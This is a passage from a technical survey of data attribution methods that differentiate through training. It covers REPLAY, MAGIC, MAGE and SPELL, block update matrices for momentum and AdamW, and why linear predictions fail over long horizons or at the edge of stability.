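Saving every second state would halve the storage at the price of half a training run. REPLAY saves far more by nesting the idea. Suppose that a run has 1,000 states, numbered 0 to 999, and that the algorithm divides each stretch into ten:

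1. Train once and save states 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. Restart from state 900 and save states 900, 910, 920 and so on up to 990.
3. Restart from state 990, save all ten states up to 999, and take the backward pass through them.
4. Delete these ten, restart from state 980, and continue in the same way. Once everything back to state 900 is finished, restart from state 800.

Storage never exceeds 30 states. In general, dividing each stretch into k parts requires storing about k logₖ T states for a run of T steps, and the restarts add at most T logₖ T steps to the original T. For 10,000 steps of GPT-2 with k = 10, that is 40 copies of the network, or 20 gigabytes, and up to 50,000 forward steps instead of 10,000. An optimiser with its own memory, such as Adam, needs more storage per state.

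A larger k requires more storage but fewer restarts. Quirke and colleagues' open-source library, Bergson, offers an alternative whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps and whose storage grows with the square root of that number. REPLAY scales the same way if k is the square root of the number of steps. With 10,000 steps and k = 100, REPLAY would store 200 states and repeat the run twice.

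Maclaurin and colleagues considered saving only some of the states but dismissed the idea as too demanding for large networks trained on thousands of batches. Nesting the saved states removes most of that demand. Computer scientists had long used similar schemes to save memory in other calculations, but Engstrom and colleagues believe they were the first to apply this nested scheme to differentiation through training.

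Engstrom and colleagues call the result a metagradient, the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to any choice made before training. In one experiment, they used metagradients to alter the pixels of 1,000 of the 40,000 images in a CIFAR-10 training set, which lowered the resulting classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same restrictions. In another experiment, they used metagradients to choose training data for an image and text model. The gain over random selection was roughly twice that of the previous best method.

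Both experiments involved recomputing the metagradient and retraining after every small change, so the results show that the derivative points in a useful direction, but not that a single derivative can predict the effect of a large change. Both also required modified training set-ups, because in many standard ones the output changes too erratically for the derivative to be useful.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom use REPLAY for data attribution by differentiating the output with respect to the weight of each training example. One backward pass gives all these derivatives. Their method, MAGIC, predicts the effect of removing any group of examples by adding up their derivatives and reversing the sign.

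For plain SGD, going back through training computes the sum formula with exact Hessians and gradients. For other optimisers, the vector carried backwards also has entries for the optimiser's memory. Ilyas and Engstrom call the derivative the "exact influence function", but it differs from the inverse-Hessian formula usually called the influence function.

They tested MAGIC on three tasks by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same randomness:

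- A ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 12 epochs. The outputs were the losses on 50 test images.
- GPT-2, fine-tuned for four epochs on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia. The outputs were the losses on 50 other passages.
- Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. The outputs were the losses on 32 questions from a general knowledge test. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

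With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97 on Gemma-2B and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The baselines, TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC, reached at most 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The fixed randomness favours MAGIC, but it is unlikely to explain the entire gap on Gemma-2B, since a good prediction of the average should still do better than guessing.

### Why an exact derivative gives inexact predictions

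MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training set, up to 20%. The derivative is exact only for very small changes in the weights. In the one-parameter model, removing a repeated example outright already caused an error of about 5%.

Removing a group adds another source of error, the interactions between different examples. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which form about 125,000 pairs. Five percent is five times as many images but 25 times as many pairs, about 3.1 million, and a first-order prediction has no terms for pairs. The LDS falls because some subsets contain more examples that reinforce or replace one another than others do. Interactions that changed every subset's output in proportion would not affect the LDS, because it depends only on how the subsets are ranked.

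The size of the fall varies between experiments. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and found that MAGIC's LDS dropped from 0.91 with 1% of the images removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. They also fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and there the LDS stayed above 0.99 with either 1% or 5% removed. This is probably because the fine-tuning started from a trained model and made only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so removing 5% of the data barely changed the course of training.

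Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as in some sense optimal among linear predictors because it is almost perfect for small removals. This optimality doesn't extend to large ones. A linear predictor fitted to models trained without 20% of the data could do better for removals of that size, although it would require retraining many models. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, keeps higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which include interactions between examples that a linear predictor leaves out. There are too many of these terms to store, so the method compresses them into random projections, computed by repeated differentiation. It then uses the projections to estimate the effect of deleting a small set of examples, provided that training is stable.

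### The price of one output

One MAGIC pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A pass for the CIFAR-10 network took 15 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. Ilyas and Engstrom describe the baselines as 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single test image.

But MAGIC needs a new pass for every output, while the baselines' running time hardly changes with the number of outputs. MAGIC would take about ten days to process a thousand test images on the same processor. It therefore loses its speed advantage after at most a hundred outputs.

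MAGIC is best suited to questions about a single number. Quirke and colleagues, who published its first open-source version in Bergson, used it to find which training text contributed to a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on 130 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from a collection of text meant to stand in for dangerous material. The output was a single number, the model's loss on a set of test questions, so one pass was enough to score every token. They then retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, and the loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random.

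Training updated only LoRA matrices in both that model and Gemma-2B, which shrinks every stored state and the vector carried backwards. This probably explains how MAGIC could handle seven billion parameters here, even though it ran out of memory at 1.5 billion in the comparison by Liu and colleagues.

*GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to estimate how much each recorded demonstration contributed to the performance of a robot that learns by imitation. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that the scores may not carry over to another seed and that the vector carried backwards can overflow in a long run.

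### Covering many outputs with few passes

A backward pass can start from any vector. If it starts from a weighted sum of output gradients, it returns, for each training example, the same weighted sum of that example's effects on the outputs. Hara and colleagues used this when they started from the average gradient over a validation set. But the pass doesn't separate the effects on the individual outputs.

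Chen, Golubovic and colleagues developed two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that estimate the individual effects from a limited number of combinations. They arrange the effects in an influence matrix, with one row per output and one column per training example. MAGIC computes this matrix row by row, so 500 outputs take 500 passes. With 50 passes, one can instead measure 50 combinations of rows and approximate each row by the closest weighted sum of those combinations.

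The right weights depend on the unknown row's inner product with each measurement, which one extra forward pass through training can provide without knowing the row. The pass treats the measurement as a list of small changes to the weights of the training examples and calculates how the final parameters would change. The inner product of that change with an output's gradient equals the measurement's inner product with the unknown row, and the same forward pass works for all the outputs. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues credit Gunn with this observation. The paper's abstract describes the methods as needing no extra computation, but its budgets count only the backward passes.

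MAGE and SPELL measure different combinations. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error in the recovered influence matrix. It calculates the inner products between all the output gradients, which are available as soon as training ends, and uses the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as its combinations. Outputs with large gradients dominate these combinations.

SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS, which counts every output equally. It first runs at least ten passes the way MAGE does and uses the results to estimate the size of each row. Later passes divide by these sizes so that outputs with small effects count as much as those with large ones, and they leave out whatever earlier passes have already measured.

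The table shows the LDS for 500 outputs with 1% of the training data removed. MAGIC gave an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories across all 500 rows.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 passes | CIFAR-10, 100 passes | TinyStories, 50 passes | TinyStories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | .34 | .45 | .39 | .55 |
| Random combinations | .25 | .36 | .32 | .45 |
| MAGE | .24 | .34 | .30 | .43 |
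| Single outputs | .22 | .34 | .27 | .41 |

SPELL did best throughout, but with a fifth of the passes it reached only about half of MAGIC's score. Choosing better combinations would not help much, because the rows differ too much for 50 measurements to capture them all. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues used the full influence matrix to calculate nearly ideal combinations, and 50 of these scored 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 on TinyStories.

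Each pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 50 passes still take as much as 150 to 250 runs, not counting the forward passes. The study did not compare SPELL with influence functions or SOURCE, which handle many outputs with much less compute, so it doesn't show whether SPELL is the better choice when that much compute is available.

MAGE had a low LDS even though it recovered the influence matrix very well. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was 0.16, compared with 0.78 for SPELL. A method can have a low relative error and still get most rows of the matrix wrong, because the rows differ enormously in size. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the largest row was hundreds of millions of times the size of the smallest, and a quarter of the images accounted for 99% of the total squared size.

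With 500 passes for these 1,000 images, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on the quarter with the largest rows and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest. SPELL scored 0.76 and 0.59. The small rows can be predicted, since MAGIC scored 0.88 on them. MAGE is therefore the better choice for finding the training data behind the largest effects, and SPELL for predicting how removals would change each output. Ranking the rows by the size of their output gradients put them almost perfectly in order of row size, so a user can check how uneven the rows are before running a single backward pass.

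## Momentum and Adam

The update matrix I − ηH applies to plain SGD, whose next step depends only on the current parameters and the current batch. Most networks are trained with optimisers that also store information about past gradients. Two runs with identical parameters can therefore move apart if their stored values differ. The product formula still holds if the deviation includes the stored values as well as the parameters.

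### Adding the velocity to the deviation

SGD with momentum stores a velocity v and updates it together with the parameters:

vₜ₊₁ = βvₜ + (batch gradient at θₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηvₜ₊₁

The momentum β is often 0.9. Write δ for the deviation of the parameters and ν for the deviation of the velocity. When both runs train on the same batch, their gradients differ by Hₜδₜ to first order, so

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)δₜ − ηβνₜ

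νₜ₊₁ ≈ Hₜδₜ + βνₜ

The update matrix for the pair (δ, ν) therefore has two rows of blocks, (I − ηH, −ηβI) and (H, βI). *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives this matrix with weight decay, which adds a multiple of the identity to H.

Skipping example j at one step changes the parameters by (η/B)gⱼ and the velocity by −(1/B)gⱼ. Stacking these two changes into one vector, with the parameter change on top, and multiplying it by the update matrix of each later step in turn gives a vector whose upper half is the change in the final parameters.

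In the one-parameter model, a momentum of 0.5 gives these values when the second run skips the first example:

| Step | Original run | Run without the first example | Parameter deviation | Velocity deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.2 | −0.11 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.58 | −0.104 | −0.06 |

Without momentum, the second step reduced the deviation to −0.06. With momentum, the deviation grows because the original run is still moving along the first example's gradient. The block matrix gives the correct value, 0.6 × (−0.1) − 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.11. Multiplying by I − ηH alone would predict a final deviation of −0.054, about half the true one.

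### The effective learning rate

With a fixed curvature σ, the blocks become single numbers. The diagonal of the matrix adds up to 1 + β − ησ, and its determinant is β(1 − ησ) + ηβσ = β. Its eigenvalues λ therefore satisfy

λ² − (1 + β − ησ)λ + β = 0.

*The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (2026) uses the same equation to study how fast training converges. For attribution, the larger eigenvalue determines how long the effect of an example lasts. The table shows about how many steps a displacement takes to halve at a learning rate of 0.1.

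| Curvature σ | Plain SGD | Momentum 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | gone in one step | 13 |
| 1 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 69 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 693 | 62 |
| 0.001 | 6,931 | 686 |

In flat directions, momentum with β = 0.9 makes the effect of earlier updates fade about ten times as fast. When ησ is small, the eigenvalues are close to β and 1 − ησ/(1 − β). The second is the eigenvalue of plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − β), called the effective learning rate. Each gradient moves the parameters by η times its size at once, by ηβ times its size at the next step, then by ηβ², and so on, for a total of η/(1 − β). The damping constant that matches a long run of m steps therefore falls from 1/(ηm) to about (1 − β)/(ηm).

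In steep directions, momentum makes displacements last longer. With momentum β = 0.9, the eigenvalues are complex when ησ is between about 0.003 and 3.8. Within this range, the displacement oscillates and shrinks by a factor of √β per step, whatever the curvature. At a curvature of 1, it changes sign about every ten steps, so whether an example raised or lowered a prediction can depend on exactly when training stopped.

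According to *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020), the effective learning rate is accurate only if the gradient changes little in the time the velocity takes to settle. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) reports experiments on LSTMs, a type of network for sequences, in which momentum values from 0.9 to 0.99 gave similar loss curves at the same effective learning rate, except early in training. In *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD*, Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) prove that SGD with and without momentum produce similar distributions of outcomes at the same effective learning rate if the learning rate is small.

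An example can affect a specific run differently even when the distributions are similar. The difference is largest at the end of training. With a momentum of 0.9, an example in the last batch has made only a tenth of its full contribution to the parameters when the run stops, and an example used ten steps before the end has made about two thirds. A formula for plain SGD at the effective learning rate would therefore overstate the effect of the last batch tenfold.

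Zhang and colleagues tested the block matrix on whole stages of training, such as a period of fine-tuning on one source of data. They estimated how skipping a stage would change a model's predictions and compared the estimates with retraining. Their baseline was an adapted version of data value embedding, which assumes plain SGD. On photographs of faces, the correlation with retraining was 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for the three stages, against 0.44, 0.63 and 0.42 for the baseline. The block matrix also did better on all three stages of a task using online comments, but it did worse on one stage for chest X-rays and about the same as the baseline on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to accounting for momentum and weight decay and partly to designing their method for stages, so the results don't isolate the benefit of including the velocity.

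### Why AdamW needs more than a shift in the parameters

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, stores two running averages for every parameter. The first moment, p, averages past gradients, and the second moment, q, averages their squares. With g for the batch gradient and c for the strength of weight decay, one step is

p ← β₁p + (1 − β₁)g

q ← β₂q + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηc)θ − η p̂/√q̂

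All operations apply to each parameter separately. The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero. After τ steps, p̂ is p/(1 − β₁^τ) and q̂ is q/(1 − β₂^τ). A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero.

Removing a gradient amounts to shifting the parameters only if the update is linear in the gradient. With momentum, the update is still linear, but removing a gradient also causes a corresponding shift in the velocity. AdamW's update is not linear in the gradient because it divides by the square root of q, a running average of squared gradients.

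Suppose the batch gradient for some parameter is 2 at the first step, and one example contributes half of it. Removing the example would halve an SGD step. In AdamW, p̂/√q̂ is 2/√4 = 1 with the example and 1/√1 = 1 without it, so both runs take the same first step. They then have the same parameters but different stored moments. If the next gradient is 1 in both runs, and β₁ and β₂ have the common values 0.9 and 0.999, the run with the example takes a step of 0.93η and the run without it takes a step of η. Tracking only the shift in the parameters would miss this difference, because that shift is zero after the first step.

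### The first-order changes

Deng and colleagues therefore remove the example from the gradient itself and follow the effect through the parameters and both moments. Let a = gⱼ/B be the example's share of the batch gradient. At the step that uses the example, the moments change to first order by

δp = −(1 − β₁)a

δq = −2(1 − β₂)ga

The exact change in q also contains the term +(1 − β₂)a². In the example above, the first-order change in q is −0.004 and the true change is −0.003. The error is large here because the example supplies half of the gradient.

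Differentiating p̂/√q̂ gives the change in the parameters after that step:

δθ = −η [δp̂/√q̂ − p̂ δq̂/(2q̂√q̂)]

Removing the training example changes the direction of the step, which gives the δp̂ term, and its scaling, which gives the δq̂ term. These terms cancel at the first step, which is why the two runs in the worked example moved together.

From then on, both runs use the same batches, and their gradients differ only by Hδθ. Each later step changes the three deviations as follows:

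δp ← β₁δp + (1 − β₁)Hδθ

δq ← β₂δq + 2(1 − β₂)g(Hδθ)

δθ ← (1 − ηc)δθ − η [δp̂/√q̂ − p̂ δq̂/(2q̂√q̂)]

The last line uses the new values of δp and δq. All three lines are linear in the deviations, so they form a 3 × 3 block update matrix, and the prediction is again a product of such matrices. Without the second moment and its scaling, the matrix reduces to the one for momentum, in the version that multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β. If β₁ is also zero and there is no weight decay, it reduces to I − ηH.

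SOURCE also has a version for Adam, but Bae, Lin and colleagues treat Adam's scaling as constant within each segment of training, which leaves out δq. Other methods account for Adam at only one step. According to *OptiSelect* (2026), one of these methods, LESS, extends TracIn to Adam's second moment and chooses better fine-tuning data than a version that assumes SGD. LESS doesn't track how the moments change through later steps.

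In *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, Liu and Li (2026) derive the same three-part system and show how much of an effect the stored moments can delay. In simulations with quadratic losses, the effect on the loss peaked after about 6 steps when they changed only the parameters, about 16 when they changed only the first moment, and about 26 when they changed only the second moment. They also replaced single batches while training two CIFAR-10 networks and ranked the replacements by their largest effect on the loss over the next 12 steps. The linear system's ranking had correlations of 0.89 and 0.76 with the true one, compared with only 0.55 and 0.57 for a ranking by the exact effect after one step.

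### Comparison with retraining

The resulting method, AdamW-influence, appeared in the earlier comparison on language models. It uses the same backward pass and outer-product Hessian as data value embedding. Since each parameter now has three deviations, it takes about three times as much memory and computation. Random projections no longer work as compression, because they mix parameters that AdamW scales separately. For larger models, the method instead keeps a random subset of the parameters, and for language models it averages the scores from ten such subsets.

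The study removed an example from a single training step, reran the rest of training, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in validation loss. Data value embedding served as the baseline that assumes SGD. There were four settings:

- a small fully connected network and a convolutional network, each trained for one epoch on about 5,000 MNIST digits
- GPT-2, trained further on 512 short texts from Wikipedia for three epochs
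- Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on 512 examples of instructions and answers for one epoch

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10⁻³ | .205 | .075 |
| Fully connected | 10⁻⁴ | .294 | .242 |
| Fully connected | 10⁻⁵ | .786 | .715 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻³ | .090 | .015 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁴ | .511 | .122 |
| Convolutional | 10⁻⁵ | .791 | .526 |
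| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | .734 | .372 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | .825 | .432 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | .842 | .480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | .276 | .156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | .342 | .197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | .665 | .330 |

AdamW-influence scored higher than the baseline in every row, and roughly twice as high in most rows for both language models. A reverse test confirmed that the formula needs to match the optimiser. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence scored 0.05.

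Even with the right formula, scores were low at high learning rates. At 10⁻², both MNIST networks scored below 0.05. The largest relative gain in the table, 500%, is a rise from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still of little use for ranking examples. The high MNIST scores come from runs in which the networks can hardly have learned much, because AdamW usually moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so 78 steps at 10⁻⁵ move it by less than 0.001. The GPT-2 results are more encouraging because fine-tuning normally uses such low learning rates. But GPT-2's scores also fell with more data and longer texts. With 1,024 texts of twice the length, the score at 10⁻⁴ was 0.33.

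The learning rate in the Llama runs also stayed below the value listed in the table, because it was set to rise over the first 100 steps and training lasted only 64.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that the optimiser matters in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. They estimated the value of each training example by retraining on random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.06. Noise in the estimates would also lower the correlation, so 0.06 probably exaggerates how much the optimiser changes an example's value.

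### Where the remaining error comes from

For the fully connected network, Deng and colleagues split the SGD formula's error into three parts. The first, optimiser mismatch, is the error that disappears when AdamW-influence replaces the SGD formula. The second is the error in the predicted parameters, converted into a change in loss. The third is everything else, including rounding and error from the final step from parameters to loss.

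The remainder was small throughout. Once the formula matched the optimiser, nearly all the error came from the predicted parameters. Mismatch between the formula and the optimiser caused a larger share of the error at lower learning rates and for examples used late in training, where linearisation causes little error.

Deng and colleagues attribute the error in the parameters to linearisation, but their calculation also replaces the Hessian with outer products, and the split does not separate the two effects. Their results for the convolutional network suggest a further source of error. Under SGD, the network's score stayed at about 0.6 as the learning rate fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, although linearisation and the Hessian approximation should hardly matter at such low rates. The most likely causes are compression and rounding, which can obscure very small changes in loss.

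Higher learning rates increased the error in the parameters throughout the run. Longer horizons also increased it, because errors accumulate. When Deng and colleagues ranked only examples from the same batch, the ranking was almost perfect for batches near the end of training, even at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The predictions at that rate were therefore good over short horizons, despite the poor overall scores.

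### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derive an estimate of how wrong each prediction is. It follows from the second-order terms that linearisation drops. For each parameter, the error added at one step is roughly proportional to

η [‖δθ‖²/√q̂ + (Hδθ)²/q̂],

where ‖δθ‖ is the size of the whole deviation and (Hδθ) is the entry for that parameter. The left-hand term comes from changes in the Hessian and would exist under SGD as well. The right-hand term comes from the squared gradient in q and is specific to Adam and its relatives. Adding these errors over the remaining steps, without tracking how later steps change them, gives the estimate. It needs one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

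The study checked this error estimate by retraining both MNIST networks without each of 4,992 examples in turn, at learning rates of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The rank correlation between estimated and actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could therefore identify the least reliable scores from the original run alone. The estimate gives the size of the error in the parameters but not its direction, so it can't be used to correct a score. Some of the correlation may also arise simply because examples with large predicted effects tend to have large errors. The study doesn't test how well the size of the predicted effect alone predicts the error.

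### Beyond a billion parameters

Llama 3.2-1B was the largest model in the study. The comparison by Liu and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, reached seven billion parameters by using random subsets of the parameters. Without this compression, the correlation on GPT-2 rose from 0.76 to 0.845, about the same as MAGIC's, but the method ran out of memory on models with 1.5 billion or more parameters. Stronger compression, with 512 parameters per layer in each subset instead of 8,192, lowered the score for the seven-billion-parameter model from 0.63 to 0.44. The runs were short and their learning rate peaked at 10⁻⁵, conditions in which linearisation works well.

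### Choosing training data with a limited look-ahead

If errors grow with the horizon, a score that covers only the next few steps may be more useful than one that covers the whole run. Deng and colleagues tested this by selecting data during training. At each step they drew a batch of candidate examples, predicted how much each would lower the validation loss a fixed number of steps later, and trained on those with the largest predicted reductions.

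For the fully connected MNIST network, they compared look-aheads of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. Lower learning rates allowed a longer look-ahead, as the error analysis predicts. Since 25 steps was the longest they tried, the best look-ahead at 10⁻⁴ may be longer.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on general instructions, keeping four of every eight candidate examples, to improve its answers to questions from another dataset. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Selecting examples with AdamW-influence and a two-step look-ahead gave a perplexity of 1.89, compared with 2.03 when the scores assumed SGD. Scoring the data over a complete earlier run and then retraining on the best examples gave 1.96 with AdamW-influence and 2.15 with TracIn.

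Selecting examples during training with AdamW-influence gave the lowest perplexity in every variant of this experiment, though its lead over selection using scores from a complete run was sometimes smaller than the variation between repeats. The shorter horizon may not explain the advantage, because scores computed during training also describe the current model rather than an earlier one that trained on different data. The experiment has no random-selection baseline, so it ranks the scoring methods but does not measure how much selection itself helps.

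## How far ahead the linear prediction holds

Deng and colleagues' predictions for AdamW were accurate over short horizons but poor over long ones, especially at high learning rates. How far ahead a linear prediction holds depends on whether later training steps shrink or enlarge the deviation, and on how much the loss curvature differs between the two runs once they have moved apart.

### When deviations grow

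With plain SGD at learning rate η, the deviation grows in directions where the curvature σ is negative or ησ exceeds 2. When η is 0.1, a curvature of −0.1 enlarges a displacement by 1% per step, or 2.7-fold over 100 steps.

In mini-batch training, the curvature changes from batch to batch, and averaging it can hide instability. Suppose a model has one parameter, the learning rate is 0.6, and the batch curvature is 0 or 4 equally often. The average curvature is 2, so full-batch gradient descent would multiply a displacement by 1 − 0.6·2 = −0.2 at each step, shrinking it by 80%. But each mini-batch step multiplies it by either 1 or −1.4. In a typical run of 100 steps, each happens about 50 times, so the displacement grows by a factor of 1.4⁵⁰, or about 20 million, which is 1.18-fold per step. The average over many runs is still almost zero because positive and negative deviations cancel. A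 method that averages Hessians over a stretch of training, as SOURCE does, would therefore predict no lasting effect.

The linear prediction fails once the two runs are so far apart that the curvature of the loss differs between them. If every batch loss is quadratic, this never happens, and the product of update matrices predicts the displacement exactly, however large it grows.

For example, the loss ¼(θ² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, where the curvature is −1. A run that starts at 0 stays there because the gradient is zero. A second run starts at 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.1.

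| Steps | Predicted deviation | True deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 70 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 13.8 | 1.00 |

The second run ends in the right-hand valley, while the linear prediction keeps growing by 10% per step. Starting ten times closer to the hilltop would lead to the same valley only 24 steps later, so a smaller initial effect keeps the prediction useful for only a little longer. If growth were 0.5% per step instead, a tenfold smaller displacement would add about 460 steps.

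If each step shrinks the deviation, the error added at each step shrinks even faster, because it is proportional to the square of the deviation. The relative error then levels off.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Hara and colleagues proved two bounds on the error of their one-epoch estimate. One is for strongly convex losses. It assumes that the curvatures of every example's loss lie between two positive numbers, λ and Λ, and that the learning rate is at most 1/Λ. If a run of m steps uses example j at step k, with a constant learning rate, the error in the predicted parameters is at most

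√(2h(λ)² + 2h(Λ)²), with h(a) = (η/B) ‖gⱼ(θₖ)‖ (1 − ηa)ᵐ⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

The quantity h(λ) is the size of the final deviation if every later step shrinks it as slowly as the assumptions allow, and h(Λ) is its size if every later step shrinks it as fast as they allow. Both quantities and the bound tend to zero as the number of later steps grows.

However, the bound doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Under the same assumptions, the true deviation is at most h(λ), so predicting that removing the example has no effect would be wrong by at most h(λ). That is less than the error the bound allows for the estimate.

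The bound for non-convex losses assumes a learning rate proportional to γ/√m, so longer runs take smaller steps. It also assumes that gradients are no larger than G, that curvatures don't exceed Λ, and that the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance. The error is then at most

(γ²mG²L/Λ) · exp(O(γΛ√m)).

For a quadratic loss, L is zero and so is the bound. The exponential comes from the worst case, in which every step enlarges the deviation by a factor of 1 + γΛ/√m. Over m steps, these factors multiply to about exp(γΛ√m). If γΛ and the constant hidden in the O are both 1, the exponential is about 22,000 for a run of 100 steps and more than 10⁴³ for a run of 10,000.

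*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) had already bounded the deviation itself, rather than the error of an estimate. The aim was to prove that models trained with SGD for a limited time perform about as well on new data as on their training data, which follows if no single example changes the model much. The proof compares two runs that make the same random choices on datasets of N examples that differ in one example. Each step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most some growth factor, and a step on the differing example adds at most twice the learning rate times G.

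| Loss | Learning rate | Bound on the expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | constant, at most 1/Λ | 2G/(λN) |
| Convex | at most 2/Λ | (2G/N) × sum of the learning rates |
| Non-convex | at most c/t at step t | (2G/(Λ(N − 1))) (m/t₀)^(Λc), if the runs are still identical at step t₀ |

In the closed form for a fixed Hessian, removing an example has an effect of at most its gradient divided by N, times 1/σ in steep directions and ηm in flat ones. The two convex bounds agree with this except for an extra factor of 2, which appears because Hardt and colleagues replace the example, removing one gradient and adding another.

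For non-convex losses, the distance grows as a power of the number of steps instead of exponentially, because learning rates of c/t add up to only about c·ln(m/t₀) after step t₀, whereas Hara and colleagues' rates add up to about γ√m. In both cases, the growth is roughly the exponential of the product of the largest curvature and the sum of the learning rates. Schioppa and colleagues derive a bound with the same kind of exponential in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*.

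These worst cases for non-convex losses require the deviation to point along the most negative curvature at every step. Hardt and colleagues checked how realistic that is by training pairs of networks on data that differed in one example. The distance between the parameters grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where their theory allowed exponential growth. The distance could grow much faster if the differing example came at the first step, most clearly in a large image classifier trained on ImageNet.

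### Training at the edge of stability

Real networks often train close to the point where ησ reaches 2. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that under gradient descent, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rises during training until it reaches 2/η, or 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. Beyond this limit, gradient descent would diverge on a quadratic loss, but on a network it becomes unstable without diverging, and the sharpness stops rising. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, and the sharpness then climbs until it reaches the new one.

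Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe the same pattern in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. The sharpness is often above 2/η, the loss oscillates but converges in the long run, and the final sharpness is just below 2/η. They constructed a simple function that behaves this way and proved why training on it ends so close to 2/η. Work on the theory continues, for example in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

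When the sharpness is 1% above the limit, the update factor in the sharpest direction is 1 − 2.02 = −1.02. If this lasted for 100 steps, a linear prediction would enlarge the deviation about sevenfold. The actual run avoids divergence because the curvature changes as the parameters move. The product of update matrices includes the curvature changes from the original run. But a run without the example oscillates slightly differently, so its curvature changes at different times, and a first-order prediction leaves out this difference.

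Lowering the learning rate doesn't keep ησ far below 2 forever, because the sharpness σ can rise to the new limit of 2/η. Short fine-tuning runs at low learning rates may end before the sharpness reaches that limit, which would help explain why unrolling works well on them.

### Which displacements training magnifies

For plain SGD, the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones is the product of all the update matrices. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) computed this derivative in full for a network with 4,810 parameters. The network was trained on small images of handwritten digits for 25 epochs, using SGD with momentum. The derivative's singular values are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks small changes to the initial parameters along a set of perpendicular directions.

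Training magnified displacements in about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude, left them almost unchanged in about 3,000, and shrank them in about 750. Belrose and Scherlis attribute the growth to non-convexity, because a convex loss with a stable learning rate would not magnify any displacements.

To test how far the linear prediction extends, they then displaced the initial parameters along one direction at a time, by distances between 0.001 and 1,000, and trained again. In one of the directions that training left unchanged, the prediction was almost perfect over the whole range. In the most magnified direction, it broke down at distances between 0.1 and 1, and even displacements below that range increasingly caused changes in other directions.

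Displacements in the unchanged directions had virtually no effect on the network's predictions for test digits, although they affected its output on random noise. The linear prediction therefore held best in directions that matter little for test digits. Training also moved the parameters little along these directions, so the gradients of training examples must lie mostly in other directions.

Skipping one example usually displaces the parameters only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.1, a batch of 64 and a gradient of length 1, the displacement is about 0.0016, well below the range in which the prediction broke down. For a network this small, the effect of removing a single example may be predictable over the whole run.

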